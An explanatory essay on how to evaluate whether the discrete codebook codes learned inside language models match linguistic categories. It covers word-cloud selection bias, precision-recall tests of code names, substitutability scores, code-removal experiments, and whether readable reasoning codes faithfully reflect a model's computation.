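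The study has 266 guesses per method, but people who saw the same codebook cloud nearly always agreed, so the results amount to little more than 19 independent observations. The gap between the methods equals about five sentences. The task was also easier than naming a code, since people only had to judge whether the words were favourable.

Four language models then rated how well each code's words or example sentences supported the model's prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The codebook averaged 1.89 and hierarchical clustering 1.68, both below 2 (fair). The judges' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.90 for toxic comments but only 0.23 for news, where 1 would mean that they ranked the methods identically. The instructions gave the judges the prediction and told them to accept a general theme. A high rating therefore means that the words are compatible with the prediction, but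 the code may also cover many unrelated words.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, trained a similar codebook on the last layer of each model. Three language models ranked its codes against clusters from k-means and hierarchical clustering, and the codebook had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These rankings only compare the methods with each other, so they don't measure how well any of them did.

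Yu and colleagues illustrate the codes with six word clouds from news text, which they describe as baseball players, football clubs, medicine, telecommunications, armed conflict and the economy. Each cloud shows a code's 100 most frequent tokens, excluding punctuation and common function words. The descriptions fit the clouds, but the filtering makes codes look more topical than they are. If a code consisted mostly of *of* and commas, its cloud would show only the other tokens.

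Six clouds are also weak evidence about a codebook of about 400 codes, because some codes will look good by chance. Suppose each of 400 codes gets ten tokens at random, and half of all tokens come from positive reviews. About nine codes will have at least nine tokens with the same label, enough for a figure with six clouds. Printing a random sample of codes alongside the best ones would show readers what is typical.

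### Testing a name on new text

A code's name is a prediction about which tokens will get that code, and researchers can check it on text they did not use to choose the name. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes a preliminary test of this kind. The team fitted codebooks inside language models and wrote search patterns for simple features of text, such as four-digit numbers that begin with 2. They measured how well single codes and single neurons picked out the matches. The codes' average precision, a measure of how well a unit separates matches from other text, was more than 30 percent higher than the neurons'.

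When no search pattern can capture a code's name, people can mark the tokens in new text that fit the name, without seeing the codes. Suppose a researcher names a code "years". In 100,000 new tokens, the model uses the code 500 times, annotators mark 400 tokens as years, and 300 tokens are in both groups. Precision is 300/500, or 60 percent, and recall is 300/400, or 75 percent. A code assigned at random would have a precision of about 0.4 percent, so the name matches the code's use far better than chance.

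The 200 other tokens with the code can suggest a better name. If most are prices and page numbers, "four-digit numbers" may be more accurate than "years". The 100 tokens that are years but have other codes show that the model has more than one code for years. Testing only clear cases would hide both problems, so the new text should include near misses, such as prices.

### When a low score hides a meaningful code

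Codes that score low against part-of-speech tags may still match other classes, such as the finer-grained or semantic classes found in many of BERT's clusters.

One response is to score codes without any labels. In 2009 Frank, Goldwater and Keller proposed a measure based on substitutability, the idea that words belong together if they can replace each other in the same place. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues explain how it works. A frame is a pair of words with exactly one word between them, such as *the … ball*. The tokens that fill the same frame form a group s, the tokens with the same code form a cluster c, and the measure compares the two groupings:

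SP = Σ |s∩c|(|s∩c| − 1) / Σ |c|(|c| − 1)

SR = Σ |s∩c|(|s∩c| − 1) / Σ |s|(|s| − 1)

The products count pairs of tokens. Precision, SP, is the share of pairs with the same code that also have the same frame. Recall, SR, is the share of pairs with the same frame that also have the same code. The substitutability score is the harmonic mean of the two.

In a toy example, the adjectives *blue*, *red* and *small* occur in the frame *the … ball*, and *fast*, *old* and *new* occur in *a … car*. If all six adjectives have one code, 12 of the 30 ordered pairs in that code share a frame, so SP is 0.40, SR is 1 and the score is 0.57. If the adjectives in each frame have their own code, the score is 1. The measure thus gives a higher score to two codes that differ semantically than to a single code for adjectives. Real text has very many frames, which keeps precision low, and Christodoulopoulos and colleagues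 observed only scores below 20 out of 100.

On Wall Street Journal text, a supervised tagger that got nearly all the tags right scored only 7.5 on substitutability. Random clusters scored 0.5, and Brown clusters scored higher than the tagger. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues suggest that the tags mark purely syntactic classes, while substitutability also depends on meaning, which unsupervised clusters tend to capture.

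Even on grammar alone, words that share a tag are not always interchangeable, and words that are interchangeable do not always share a tag. The Penn tagset separates *the* from *its*, although either can come before *ball*. It gives the base forms of *do* and *put* the same tag, although "What do you want?" is grammatical and "What put you want?" is not. A model that grouped *the* with *its* would score lower on V, even though the text supports that grouping well.

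However, the substitutability score is biased towards Brown clustering, because its frames consist of neighbouring words, which Brown clustering also relies on. The result shows that part-of-speech tags are one reasonable grouping among several, not that Brown clusters describe English grammar better.

Even merging tags can lower a score, as it did when Christodoulopoulos and colleagues reduced a set of 17 tags to 13. The systems they tested did worse because some had learned to separate kinds of punctuation that the smaller set combined. Researchers who suspect that codes follow other classes can score them against semantic tags, topics or finer grammatical features, with a type-level shuffle for each. Trying many sets of classes makes an accidental match more likely, so they should confirm the best match on new text.

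### Whether the model uses the category

A high score shows that the codes contain information about a category, but the rest of the model may not use that information, or may not use the codes at all. Kaiser and Bengio measured how much their models used the codes by comparing the uncertainty about each word with and without them. With one 16-bit code for every eight words, the codes supply 2 bits per word, so the uncertainty about each word would fall by 2 bits if those bits were perfectly useful.

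| Model | Fall in uncertainty, bits per word | Share of the supplied bits |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1.10 | 55% |
| Translation model | 0.37 | 19% |
| Translation model, codes from another training method | None | 0% |

A researcher could still compare the codes in the last row with parts of speech and might find a match, but it would not show anything about how the model translates. The measure also suggests that codes that are easy to name may use less of their capacity. The eight-character codes that stood for words like *gallery* used 35 percent of their capacity, while the 32-character codes that were hard to name used 59 percent.

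These percentages reflect all the information in the codes, so they cannot show whether the category itself matters. The same is true of the gain in translation quality from correct codes in Bao and colleagues' model and the rise in recognition errors when researchers overwrote Mimi's codes.

Testing whether a model uses its codes as linguistic categories requires changing a code and checking how the output changes. In a translation model with one code per word, a researcher could choose a position where the model would produce a noun and replace its code with one that mostly covers verbs. If the model uses the codes as parts of speech, it should tend to produce a verb there. With a different noun code, it should produce a different noun.

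Random swaps are a necessary control, and they should involve codes that are about as far apart and as common as those in the swaps being tested. Codes for the same part of speech probably lie close together in the codebook, so swapping one noun code for another disturbs the decoder less, whatever the codes represent. A swap can also create a code sequence unlike any in training, and the model may then produce nonsense for reasons unrelated to grammar.

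Instead of swapping single codes, a test can remove information by shuffling codes between tokens. Shuffling them among tokens with the same tag preserves the part of speech and destroys most other information. Shuffling them over all tokens destroys the part of speech too. For example, the decoder's uncertainty might be 2.0 bits per word with the correct codes, 3.2 bits after the shuffle within tags, and 4.0 bits after the full shuffle. The full shuffle would then add 2.0 bits, and preserving the part of speech would make the increase 0.8 bits smaller. A shuffle within frequency bands should follow, because if it reduces the increase by as much, the decoder may be using frequency instead of part of speech.

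### Published experiments on removing codes

Garg and colleagues removed codes from the vector that represents a whole text. For each text, they took the codebook vector z of its most influential word and subtracted the part of the text's vector x that points in the same direction:

x′ = x − (x·z / ‖z‖²) z

For example, if x is (3, 1) and z is (1, 1), then x·z is 4 and ‖z‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). They trained a small classifier to predict the text's label from unchanged vectors, then measured its accuracy on the changed ones. For comparison, they also removed random directions and other codes in use. The table gives accuracy in percent.

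| Model and texts | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another code | The word's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reviews | 88 | 82 | 62 | 6 |
| RoBERTa, comments | 91 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| RoBERTa, news | 73 | 69 | 29 | 10 |
| BERT, reviews | 82 | 82 | 78 | 53 |
| BERT, comments | 90 | 90 | 86 | 74 |
| BERT, news | 75 | 74 | 74 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, reviews | 87 | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5, comments | 83 | 84 | 65 | 58 |
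| Qwen2.5, news | 89 | 89 | 71 | 75 |

Removing the word's own code lowered performance the most in eight of the nine cases. Comparing it only with random directions would have exaggerated how specific this effect is. In RoBERTa's news vectors, removing a random direction lowered performance by 4 points, but removing an unrelated code lowered it by 44. This is probably because the codebook vectors there are nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so removing any of them removes much of what they share. In BERT's vectors for comments, where the average similarity is only 0.31, removing an unrelated code lowered performance by 4 points. Garg and colleagues also favoured unrelated codes that were far from the word's own code, which makes the control a weaker test.

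RoBERTa's accuracy on the reviews fell to 6 percent apparently because the subtraction pushed most texts across the boundary between positive and negative. If the subtraction had only removed information about the label, accuracy would have fallen to about 50 percent, since the two classes are roughly equal in size. Reversing the classifier's predictions would make them right 94 percent of the time, so information about the label is still present. The result shows that the direction strongly affects the label, but the drop in accuracy does not measure how much information the code held.

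The experiment also measures the effect on a separate classifier, which may rely on features that the language model does not use. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing whether the language model uses the code. They removed the code's direction from the vector that determines the model's own prediction, then measured the change in the model's confidence.

| Texts and model | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
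|---|---|---|---|
| News, RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| Reviews, Llama 2 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Comments, Llama 2 | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The RoBERTa result supports the claim that these directions affect the prediction, but the three methods are almost equal, so it gives no reason to prefer the codebook's way of grouping tokens. The codebook has a clearer advantage for Llama 2, though all the changes there are small. Both studies removed directions related to sentiment, toxicity or topic, and neither tested whether a language model uses codes as parts of speech.

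### Other models, languages and tagsets

A result from one model on English newspaper text may not hold elsewhere. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues ran part-of-speech induction systems on the English text of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and on its translations into seven languages, always with 45 clusters and 14 tags. The V scores below are calculated from their published figures for Brown clustering and for Clark's system, a similar method that also tends to group words with similar spelling.

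| Language | Brown | Clark |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Romanian | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Bulgarian | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Slovene | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Hungarian | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Serbian | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Czech | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Estonian | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The content is the same in every row, but each method's scores differ by about 0.15. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods suit English best. Differences in tag entropy, which change the highest possible V, may explain part of the gap. In languages with many word endings, each word also appears in more forms, so a text of about 7,000 sentences provides less evidence about each form.

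The ranking of the systems can also change with the corpus. On the Wall Street Journal corpus, a newer system that uses spelling had a V of 0.68, slightly ahead of Clark's 0.66, but on the novel, Clark's system was clearly the best.

Codebooks also behave differently across models, even with the same texts and training method. Garg and colleagues compared pairs of film-review sentences with some vocabulary in common. In RoBERTa, pairs with the same label shared 4.3 times as many of their codes as pairs with different labels. The ratio was 1.3 in BERT and 1.05 in Llama 2.

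The choice of layers can reverse a result, so a claim about RoBERTa's codes in general would be too broad. With RoBERTa on film reviews, removing the influential word's code lowered accuracy from 88 to 6 percent when the codebook linked layers 8 and 12, but raised it from 54 to 71 percent when the codebook linked layers 4 and 8.

### Codes trained to be readable

Researchers can train a model so that its codes translate into text, instead of interpreting the codes after training. Chang, Liu and colleagues did this for mathematical reasoning in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026). Language models usually solve word problems better if they write out their steps, but this takes many tokens. Chang and colleagues replaced the written steps with a short sequence of codes.

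They turned about a million written solutions into images, encoded the images, and learned a codebook of 10,000 codes, along with a decoder that rebuilds the written solutions from the codes. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce a sequence of codes followed by an answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers. They also gave it a smaller reward if another language model could reach the correct answer from the question and the decoded text.

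With a model of 4 billion parameters, this method solved 63.3 percent of a set of grade-school problems, using an average of 6.5 codes. Writing out the steps solved 81.2 percent with 127 tokens, and answering immediately solved 26.2 percent. The reward for useful decoded text contributed 3.7 points. When the researchers stopped the model after four codes, average accuracy over four sets of problems fell from 63.2 to about 50.8 percent, which shows that the codes affect the answers.

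The decoded text often follows the right calculation. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded text multiplies 60 by 3 to get 180, then by 3 again to get 540, the correct answer. The decoder receives only the codes and not the question, so the codes must have encoded much of this calculation. But the text gives the distance in miles, and in another problem it changes the name Eliza to Ethan. Chang and colleagues regard such errors as trivial because the arithmetic is still correct.

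A third example is harder to dismiss. The problem is to find how many years a lemon tree takes to make money if it costs $90 to plant and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers 1. The decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135 and then multiplies that by 12, which is irrelevant to the answer. The decoder may have decoded the codes incorrectly, or the codes may never have contained the relevant numbers. The model still has access to the question when it answers, so it may have solved this problem without relying much on the codes.

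Training for readability therefore makes it likely that the codes yield sensible text on problems like those in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the text describes how the model reached its answer. The extra reward doesn't guarantee this either, because the second language model is also given the question and could sometimes solve the problem despite a useless explanation. Researchers could test this directly with the same kind of swap used for parts of speech. They would replace a code so that the decoded text for the sprints gives 240 instead of 180, then check whether the model's answer changes from 540 to 720.
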